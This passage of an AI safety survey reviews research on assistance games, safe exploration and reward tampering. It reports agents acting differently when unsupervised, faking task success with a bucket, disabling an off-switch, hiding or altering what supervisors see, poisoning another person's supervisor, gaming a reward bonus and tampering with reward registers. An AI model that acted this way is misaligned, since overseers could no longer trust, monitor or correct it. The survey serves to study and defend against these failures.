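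The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching ahead. Searching ahead requires predicting what will happen next and how valuable it will be, and here both depend on the hidden plan. The network therefore also learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and the search uses those predictions. The table shows results with a simulated person, averaged over 1,000 attempts at houses outside the training set.

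| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The simulated person is this system's bridging law, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight versions of it. The versions that assumed people build optimally or nearly optimally predicted real people's actions poorly. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these versions also performed worst. The best versions combined planning with imitation of five people whose building sessions the researchers had recorded, and they finished about as much of the house as real people did. These results give some experimental support to Armstrong's complaint about noisy rationality, at least in Minecraft.

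Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero scored 3.1 and an expert human scored 4.0. An assistant trained to imitate the expert scored 1.7. Its training was similar to how developers train a language model on sample answers before they collect ratings. Participants were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others.

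These experiments tested whether an assistant can learn and help, but they barely tested manipulation, because each participant saw the plan as a transparent overlay that the assistant could not change. Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user would earn the assistant nothing, because the score would depend on the task description. They did not compare their method with full training on human ratings, which is difficult to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

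Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left open how two independent players would come to coordinate. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two players who must learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. They measure *assistance regret*, which is how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

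### When a helpful assistant hides things

An assistant may have reason to limit what its supervisor sees, even when the two share exactly the same goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the assistant nor the supervisor sees everything.

An assistant may hide options to pass on something it knows. If it can see which versions of a program will work on the supervisor's computer, and has no other way to tell the supervisor, it does best to remove the versions that won't work from the list. It no longer has this reason to hide options if it can send a message, though Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time and people misunderstand them.

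The assistant may also alter what the supervisor sees in order to learn their preferences. Suppose the supervisor has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant is trying to learn which of two very different types they prefer. It can make one of the computers look like the other type and watch which one they pick. It doesn't need to do this if the supervisor can tell it what they prefer, or is playing the game optimally. This case shows that Shah's result does little to protect the supervisor, because the assistant misleads them to make its own beliefs more accurate, without biasing those beliefs.

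Finally, the assistant may withhold information to make a decision easier. Suppose a supervisor has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which is right and how much it is worth, while a summary shows only which is right, leaving the supervisor to value it at 4, the average. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, a supervisor who reads the summary scores about 3.93 on average, and one who reads the manual scores about 3.86, because a supervisor who sees that the difference is small often chooses wrongly. The assistant therefore offers the summary, even if neither it nor the supervisor has private information. This result depends on taking noisy rationality literally as a model of human error.

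### Other people's assistants

Conservation of expected evidence constrains what an agent can do to its own beliefs, but it doesn't stop the agent from interfering with what another agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people in a pandemic, each with an AI assistant that can make two types of vaccine. The people want the two types in different proportions, and each assistant learns what to make by observing what the people say. One assistant can poison the other's supervisor, who then gives no feedback. It may do so to change what the other assistant learns, and therefore which vaccines that assistant makes.

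Ward's remedy is to have every assistant assume that all people have similar preferences. What the other person says is then evidence about the assistant's own supervisor, and poisoning that person would destroy the evidence. Shah objected that this works temporarily at best, because once the assistant has learned all it can, the other person's words give it no new information and the motive to manipulate them returns. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward had raised both problems in the post and was unsure about endorsing the assumption. Another drawback is that an assistant might interrogate the other person to extract as much information as possible.

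Manipulation also makes a person's behaviour unreliable evidence of their preferences for everyone else. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which person behaves in which way, then that person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. An observer who can't tell whether manipulation has taken place faces the same difficulty even if none has.

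## Avoiding harm during learning: AI Safety Gridworlds, Parenting and ReQueST

An agent with no reason to steer or avoid its supervisor can still do damage, because it does not yet know what the supervisor minds. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and seeing what reward they bring. In the rug room, such an agent walks on the rug and then learns that doing so loses 3 points. The rug can survive this, but Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that the same method requires a car to drive off a cliff before it learns not to.

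A heavier penalty does not solve this, because the agent still receives it only after falling. The agent will usually fall again, since most learning agents keep making random moves for a long time in case they find something better. Suppose an agent moves at random one time in ten, and one of its four possible moves leads over the edge. Even if it has already learned to avoid the edge, it will fall about once in every 40 steps it spends beside it.

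The ideal player of an assistance game would ask before acting, but only if its prior gave some weight to the possibility that the supervisor might object, and someone has to include that possibility in the prior. Researchers call the problem of learning without causing harm in the process *safe exploration*.

### Two scores for one agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of grid worlds to test safe exploration and seven related problems. Each world is at most ten squares by ten, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. In worlds with a goal square, the agent usually earns 50 points for reaching it and loses 1 point per step.

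Each world has two scoring rules. The reward function gives the agent the points it trains on. The *performance function*, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers actually want. In a rug room built this way, the visible reward might count only the door and the moves, while the hidden score also subtracts 3 points for the rug. The hidden score also rewards reaching the goal, so an agent that stands still, though safe in all of these worlds, can score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously.

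Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent in 2017, A2C and Rainbow. Rainbow estimates the value of each action, as the Q-learning agents in the career gridworld did, while A2C adjusts its policy directly. They ran each algorithm 20 times in each world, for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

In *island navigation*, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the run. The robot is always given its distance from the nearest water, and the designers want it to keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. The visible reward and the hidden score are identical here, so a robot that eventually learns to walk safely to the goal gets the maximum on both. A2C and Rainbow both learned to do this, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They could have used the distance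 reading to avoid the water, but neither algorithm had a mechanism for obeying a constraint.

In *absent supervisor*, the shortest way to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in a randomly chosen half of the runs. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so ignorance is not the problem. It loses 30 points for stepping on the tile, but only when the supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the 30 points either way, because the designers want the agent to go the long way whether or not anyone is watching.

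Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, which is optimal under the visible reward. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They suggest penalising an agent when its actions depend on the supervisor's presence, or inspecting it at random so that it always has an incentive to behave as if it were being watched. Random inspections require that the agent cannot detect them, which is not the case in this gridworld.

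In *tomato watering*, the agent waters plants by walking onto their squares. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns points for each plant that *looks* watered, while the hidden score counts the plants that really are. If the agent walks onto the square with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

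One could object that this test is unfair, because nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that waters the whole garden at once. Leike and colleagues accept that the worlds with differing scores can seem unfair, but they consider the mismatch realistic. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) call the poor results unsurprising, because nobody had designed these algorithms to solve such problems.

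Leike and colleagues also argue that problems like the tomatoes deserve priority over problems like the island. An agent that breaks in the water loses reward, so it has an incentive to correct itself, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to fix the fault. The agent does eventually learn to avoid the water, but only after more than 100 robots have broken, so the incentive does little to help whoever has to pay for them.

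### Asking before stepping

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) replaced the reward in these gridworlds with a supervisor, whom they call the agent's parent. They assume the supervisor already understands the dangers, as parents usually do. Their method has four components.

*Human guidance* has the agent ask for help in unfamiliar surroundings. Before each move, the agent looks at the four squares next to it and counts how often it has asked for help in that situation. If it has asked f times, it asks again with probability pᶠ, where p is a number the designers choose. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, asks half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. When it asks, it offers the supervisor two possible moves. The supervisor can choose one, accept either, or reject both, in which case the agent proposes another pair.

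The agent uses *human preferences* in familiar situations. It records short clips of its own behaviour and later asks the supervisor to compare two that start from the same situation. One clip shows the move the agent currently rates highest, and the other shows an alternative.

*Direct policy learning* uses the answers to train the agent's policy to predict which move the supervisor prefers. Frye and Feige leave out the learned reward function used in the 2017 Atari system. They argue that an agent with one would still try dangerous moves repeatedly while it learned to maximise that function.

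They had another reason for leaving it out. When a supervisor compares clips of equal length, adding the same number to the reward for every step changes none of the comparisons. But it can change which complete path is best, because complete paths differ in length. In the suite's *side effects* world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a longer path that leaves it movable. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for pushing the box into a corner.

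| Path | Steps | Original total | Total with 1 point less per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Keep the box movable | 7 | 1 | −6 |

Both reward functions fit the supervisor's answers equally well, but an agent that maximises the second one ruins the box. Designers can set the average reward by experiment, but they would have to do this again for every task, and Frye and Feige count this experimentation as a new type of unsafe exploration.

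The last component, *maturation*, lets the agent become better than its supervisor. An agent that only copies approved moves will be short-sighted if the supervisor is. The agent therefore learns first from clips one move long, then from clips of two moves, then three. In a two-move clip, it tries something new with the first move and chooses the second with the policy it learned from one-move clips. Frye and Feige explain this with a chess teacher who can see only one move ahead. The teacher may not recognise a brilliant first move by itself, but will prefer it after seeing what it leads to. If the second move were also part of a deeper plan, the teacher might not see its purpose and might mark the clip down.

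If the supervisor's judgement is perfect and each stage finishes before the next begins, this procedure is equivalent to *value iteration*, a standard way of computing the best policy:

V_T(s) = max over actions a of [r + V_{T−1}(s′)].

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. V_T is the value of choosing the next T moves as well as possible and then following the supervisor's policy. Each step added to the clip delays the supervisor's policy by one step, so the policy's flaws matter less.

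### Deaths, buttons and buckets

Frye and Feige tested the method on the island, training each version of the agent from scratch 1,000 times. A program played the supervisor. The table shows the average number of times the agent drowned before it learned the best policy.

| Method | Deaths | Questions before a move | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
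| Direct policy learning without guidance | 47 | – | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth agents needed about the same number of answers, but the second drowned 47 times and the fourth less than once on average. The second agent asked about moves it had already made, so the timing of the questions mattered more for safety than their number. The fourth agent still drowned occasionally because even p = 0.99 leaves a small chance that it will not ask.

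In the absent-supervisor world, Frye and Feige trained the agent on 50 questions, always with the supervisor present, and then removed the supervisor. In 100 trials the agent never chose the yellow tile, although in 4 of them the change of scene made it walk into a wall. An ordinary agent also receives rewards in unsupervised runs, from which it learns that the tile carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. The parented agent receives no feedback when unsupervised, so the supervisor's absence is just an unfamiliar detail of the room. Coping with unfamiliar details is a separate problem, which the agent mostly handled here.

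The *off-switch* world has a square that freezes the agent half the time, and a button that disables the square. In the 2017 experiments, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. After 50 questions, the parented agent did not press it in any of 100 trials. To test whether lessons carry over, Frye and Feige generated 50 layouts of the side-effects world in which the agent had to move a box. An agent trained on up to 40 of them needed fewer questions to master the other ten.

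Frye and Feige used the tomato garden to test maturation. The simulated supervisor's own strategy, walking clockwise round the garden, watered about two plants in a ten-step run. An ordinary agent watered more than five, once Frye and Feige had removed the bucket so that it could not cheat. The parented agent came close to the best possible result after training on clips of up to four moves, with 1,000 questions at each length. That is 4,000 questions for a garden of 13 plants, which would be a lot for a human parent to answer.

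The parented agent avoided the bucket because the simulated supervisor would never approve of a clip in which the agent used it. All of these safety results depend on a simulated supervisor that had access to the true reward, had a safe policy of its own and answered without error. Frye and Feige say that future tests should drop the assumption of perfect feedback. A real supervisor who saw only the agent's view of the garden might well prefer the clip with the bucket.

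A supervisor also has to know what a proposed move would do. This is clear when an agent in a gridworld asks whether to go up or left, but not when the choice is between two sets of motor commands. Frye and Feige suggest that an agent in a more complex world could show the supervisor a video forecast of each option, for which it would need a model that predicts the consequences of its actions.

### Questions about things that have not happened

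Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) start from such a model in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), is for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works or which situations are unsafe. The supervisor knows which situations are unsafe but has limited time to answer questions.

First, the system trains one model to generate starting situations and another, the *dynamics model*, to predict what follows each action. The training data can come from random behaviour or from people demonstrating safe behaviour, and need not include the task the agent will eventually perform.

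Next, the system generates behaviour to ask about. It starts with an imagined sequence of actions, calculates how small changes to the actions would alter some quantity, and adjusts the sequence to maximise that quantity. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes four kinds of sequence and what each looked like in a car-racing game where the car should stay on the road.

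| The sequence has | What it is for | In the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain reward | Settling disagreements among several reward models | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | Exposing behaviour that the model wrongly thinks is good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | Collecting examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
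| The most novelty | Covering situations nobody has yet asked about | The car stays still |

The supervisor gives a reward to each step of the imagined sequence, and the system retrains its reward model on these rewards. Then it generates new sequences. The search described in the second row could catch a mistake like the endless Pong rally before the agent has played a game, because the system would look for behaviour with an unreasonably high predicted reward and show it to the supervisor.

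The agent acts in the real environment only once the supervisor is satisfied with the reward model. It imagines many possible sequences of actions, carries out the beginning of the best one, and then plans again. Because it checks consequences in the model first, it does not have to fall into a trap to learn about it.

The early experiments used simulated supervisors. In one, an agent on a flat square had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during the test. Agents trained only with questions about their real behaviour found the goal quickly but never learned about the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70 to 90% of test runs. With enough questions, the ReQueST agent never crashed in the test and reached the goal in about 60 to 80% of runs. It also did much better than the other agents in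 the racing game.

Leike and Reddy report a trade-off between realistic and informative questions. If the system searches only for informative behaviour, it may leave the range in which its dynamics model is reliable and ask the supervisor about things that could never happen. If it stays close to what is likely, it learns less from each answer. The best balance and the usefulness of the four kinds of question differed between tasks.

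### Apples beside a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST in a simulated three-dimensional arena, with real people supplying all the data. The agent receives a small, first-person colour image of the arena. It has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to see as much of it as they could without falling. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings, from which the dynamics model learned to predict what the agent would see next. Training the reward model took only ten more hours of work. A contractor watched clips generated by the dynamics model and drew a curve under each one that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom as soon as it came too close to the edge.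 The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 showed behaviour to which the reward model gave especially high or low scores.

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with the true reward. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. When they raised the penalty for a fall from 1 point to 5 or 10 to discourage this, the agent failed to learn the task. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and contractors caused all of them. The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs.

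Another version of the arena has walls and two red blocks, and the distance between the blocks sets the agent's reward. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level until the end of the run, and it barely learned to eat apples. Contractors had marked closeness to the blocks as bad, and the ReQueST agent was the only one that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

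The ReQueST agent also found a loophole. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the agent would have scored highest by walking up to one and standing there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points for eating, the only part of the reward that a programmer wrote by hand. The agent earned it whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would if an apple had just vanished. Sometimes the agent approached an apple, turned sharply away, looked back and did it again, collecting the bonus without eating anything.

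Two details weaken the claim that the agent learned without risk. The imagined runs were too inaccurate to check in advance whether a finished agent was safe. Rahtz and colleagues also chose their reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that nobody could do this where a fall would do real harm.

### Picturing a danger nobody has met

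ReQueST can teach an agent to avoid a danger only if its model can generate that danger, or something close to it, for the supervisor to judge. The 2019 experiments hardly tested whether it can. For the flat square, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the model by hand, so it could simulate the agent in the trap without having learned anything about that corner. In another experiment, with handwritten digits, the generator had been trained on every digit. The racing model was trained on random driving, which may itself take the agent to unsafe places.

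The three-dimensional study included a better test. Some contractors had fallen off the edge or touched the blocks, so the dynamics model's training data included a few accidents. Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained one, trained a new dynamics model, collected new curves for its clips and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were not significantly less safe than the original ones.

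This is good evidence that a system can learn to avoid an accident it has never seen. But the contractors had been told to go to the edges of the arena, so the remaining recordings still showed the view from beside a drop. The people drawing the curves gave the lowest mark for coming too close to a drop, without waiting for a fall, so the model only had to predict the approach.

Some dangers arise suddenly, with no gradual lead-up. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, or hoping that the agent will stick to behaviour it has learned is good and never come near bad behaviour. The second suggestion would not have worked for the red blocks, because they stood between the agent and the apples.

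A model can also depict a danger too poorly for anyone to recognise. The imagined arena sometimes became a jumble of colours, and the instructions told contractors to mark such clips as neutral. If a model blurred the situations missing from its data, the system would learn that they were harmless. The model also made the opposite error, generating red blocks in arbitrary places when the real ones were out of view at the start of a run. Rahtz and colleagues therefore changed the agent's starting positions to keep the blocks in sight.

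Even a perfect picture helps only if the supervisor can recognise the problem it shows. Anybody can recognise a cliff, but Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may find ways to tamper with their own rewards that people cannot recognise. They think supervisors will need help from other methods in those cases.

Exploration can also be dangerous for the people who do it. Contractors aren't hurt when they fall off a simulated platform, but someone exploring a real factory for the same purpose might be. Few people could explore safely while flying a helicopter, let alone supply 160 hours of recordings. The risk is lowest where people already do the work and the system only has to record them.

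### Using recordings, and asking less

If the imagined scenes are unreliable, a system can ask about existing recordings instead. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) select from old recordings the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree most, and ask a person which clip in each pair is better. The system then learns a policy from the same recordings, so neither stage requires the agent to act or anyone to build a simulator. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points. After a small number of comparisons, the robot learned to circle anticlockwise, which it had never done in the recordings.

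Learning from recordings alone avoids new accidents during learning, but the person can judge only what was recorded. Rahtz and colleagues add that, without a simulator, running the finished policy in the real world may be the only way to find out whether it is safe. Shin and colleagues also found that good results on a standard test may be weak evidence that a system has learned what people want. On many benchmarks, agents did as well or better when every reward in the recordings was replaced with zero, especially when the recordings showed only experts.

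Later work has concentrated on the supervisor's time. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robot weighs how informative each form of feedback would be, how much effort it would take the person, and how likely the person is to answer. It learns a penalty for side effects from the answers. Anand and Saisubramanian tried the method with people and a physical robot.

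*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a system that learns which parts of an agent's behaviour are unsafe from a person's judgments of whole stretches of it. The system requests a judgment only when the agent does something new, which reduces the number of requests. In simulated driving and other safety benchmarks, its agents did nearly as well as agents given the true cost function from the start. But the person judges behaviour only after it has happened, so the agent can still have an accident first, like the island agent that learned from clips of its own drownings.

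## Learning from feedback the agent can corrupt: REALab and decoupled approval

When the agent in the tomato garden put the bucket over its head, it earned reward for plants that were still dry. A supervisor can't prevent this kind of failure just by knowing exactly what they want and reporting it honestly, because the feedback changes before it reaches the agent.

### True reward and observed reward

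*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state two rewards. The *true reward* measures what the designers want, and the *observed reward* is what the agent receives. A *corruption function* turns the true reward into the observed one, leaving it unchanged in most states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward there is 1, the maximum, while the true reward is 0. This error doesn't average out over many visits, as ordinary noise would, because the shower produces the same wrong reading every time.

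An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true reward function from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's.

The proof pairs each possible world with a twin. If baking cakes is worth 1 and the shower is worth 0 in one world, the values are swapped in the other. The twin's corruption function undoes the swap, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. It therefore loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. A robot that always bakes gets all of the true reward in the first world and none in the second. The most it can guarantee is half, by splitting its time between baking and the shower.

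This theorem allows absurd kinds of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also tried an easier setting, in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats it purely as evidence about the true reward, as the player of an assistance game would. They constructed cases with n states that might be corrupt, in which both agents lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.99 when n is 100. The second agent fails too because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. It settles in the state whose observed reward looks most promising, which may be a corrupt state such as the shower.

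### Hearing about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it has no other evidence to correct the error. The robot would do better if it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. Everitt and colleagues use the term *decoupled* feedback for information about one state that the agent gets from another.

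Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An agent that learns each state's value only while in that state can observe the same two values, but it can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

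More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it receives reports on each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With q = 3, for example, at most three of seven reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

Careful human evaluations can meet this condition if the agent receives them after returning to a secure laboratory. Stories about human behaviour might also meet it, because an agent can hear them in many places. Assistance games often don't, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, as in the example where the agent misread its supervisor and got stuck in the wrong state. The guarantee also assumes that corruption depends on the agent's location. That assumption fits a broken sensor, but not a supervisor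 who is mistaken about showers and will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is.

Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of picking the state with the highest. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares, with one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9. A Q-learning agent observed a reward of about 0.92 per step, but its true reward was less than 0.04. With the best of three thresholds, the quantilising agent's true reward averaged 0.38 with one good square and 0.77 with four. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt square stayed there.

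### Changing the reward function or changing what it sees

The 2017 model treats all wrong reward readings alike. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can cause one. The agent can change the reward function, including by changing the feedback that trains it, or it can feed false information to an unchanged function. A self-driving car does the second if it exploits a bug in its satellite navigation to appear to have arrived. Neither category includes an agent that exploits a loophole in a badly written reward function without tampering with how the reward is produced.

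They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, which draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. In the diagram for the first kind of tampering, the designers want the agent to use the path that runs from its action to the next state of the world, and from that state to the reward. A second path runs from the action to the reward function in force at the next step, and from there to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward it is maximising. The diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't establish one, because an arrow only means an effect is possible.

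The running example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. The agent corrects the mistake if it walks through the user's square, and it can also reach squares that switch the rewards directly.

| How the agent scores its plans | Its reason to influence the reward function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
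| By the rewards it will observe | To make it pay more | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, foreseeing later changes | To protect it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if it would never change | None | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| By a fixed reward function, with corrections as evidence about it | To get better evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
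| By the reward function a default policy would have produced | To learn what that function is | Collects diamonds |

Scoring by the current reward function removes the arrow from the next reward function to the reward, but a longer path remains because the next reward function determines the agent's own next action, which affects the world. That path led the delivery robot to avoid the restaurant. It disappears if the agent plans as though its current goal will govern all its later actions, as in Holtman's design, but such an agent benefits from a correction only if it happens to pass the user. The last row is the counterfactual learner from the career gridworld. That agent and the one that treats corrections as evidence do have an incentive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that they might interrogate the user to get it.

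These results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

With false inputs, the agent's action changes how its observations relate to the world, which changes the observation and then the reward. One remedy is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has done and seen. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function of this kind exists that rewards only following that policy, but anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

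A more practical remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's *beliefs* about the world. An agent that has covered its camera with pictures of diamonds may still believe there are no diamonds in the goal area. The remedy works only if the agent plans as if its way of forming beliefs will not change, the reward function reads those beliefs correctly, and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

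### Asking about one action while taking another

All these designs describe what an ideal planner would want. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead examines which behaviour the learning algorithm reinforces. Its agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for a single action that takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent can then be short-sighted and choose whichever action has the highest expected approval at each step. Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014.

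Short-sightedness alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If an action immediately inflates the score the supervisor gives it, the algorithm will reinforce that action. The supervisor can prevent this by scoring each action before the agent takes it, as in Parenting, but must then be available at every step. *Decoupled approval* instead draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only about the one it asked about.

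In a small example from Uesato and colleagues, an agent chooses between a desired action with a true approval of 1 and a corrupting action with a true approval of 0 that adds 10 points to the next score. Suppose the policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Average observed score | Ask about the action taken | Ask about an independently drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Desired action | 1 | 6 |
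| Corrupting action | 10 | 5 |

In the second column, the agent takes the corrupting action half the time, no matter which action it asks about. Both scores therefore rise by 5, and the desired action keeps its true lead of 1 point.

The general argument is short. Let a be the action taken, k the action asked about, d(k) its true approval, and c the corruption that a causes. A *policy gradient* algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters by the observed score multiplied by g(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Formally, g(k) is the gradient of log π(k), where π(k) is the policy's probability of choosing k. The average update in a given state is

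E[(d(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[d(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)].

The last term splits into a product only because a and k are independent. It is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

E[g(k)] = Σ π(k) · ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

That leaves E[d(k) · g(k)], the average update the agent would have received without corruption. Individual updates can still be far off, so corruption makes learning noisier.

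### When the corruption does not cancel

The proof holds only if the corruption adds a fixed amount to whatever score the supervisor gives. If an action instead replaces every score with the same number, the agent learns nothing from the supervisor for as long as the scores are being replaced.

Corruption that favours one answer is worse. Suppose the corrupting action persuades the supervisor to add 10 points only to questions about that action. If the policy is equally likely to take either action, the corrupting action scores 5 on average and the desired action scores 1, so the algorithm reinforces the corrupting one. The desired action would score higher if the policy took the corrupting one less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantee could extend to cases where such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it. They also concede that their assumption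 about corruption is too strong for many real settings.

A subtler failure appears in Q-learning. The action the agent takes and the action it asks about are independent at any given moment, but the policy changes during training. In periods when the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent often takes that action and often asks about it, so its estimate for that action includes more of the inflated scores. The remedy is to make the update larger when the agent asks about an action it rarely chooses. In 100 runs of the small example, the corrected algorithm preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling in none. An algorithm can therefore learn to tamper even when the action it is scoring has no effect on the score, which is hard to see if one starts by assuming what the agent maximises.

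The method also needs accurate approval, which is harder to give under decoupling because the supervisor has to judge an action whose results nobody will see.

### Apples and movable rewards

Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't test any of this. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a three-dimensional world without such a channel. All feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects that store a number, for instance as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the number by bumping into a register or carrying it off. The red blocks in Rahtz and colleagues' arena worked similarly.

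The simulator still keeps the true score for evaluation, and researchers can compare the number written to a register with the number the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to eat the small ones first. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards and did not account for tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their agents for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampered if the written and observed numbers ever differed by more than 10.

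| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

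The last agent had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% rate roughly indicates how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate.

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval rather than decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval gathered apples as intended and tampered only when their route happened to take them past a register. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering, a reduction larger than the roughly 3-point variation between repeated runs. Its effect on the policy-gradient agent's true score was 0.3 points, which is too small to support a conclusion.

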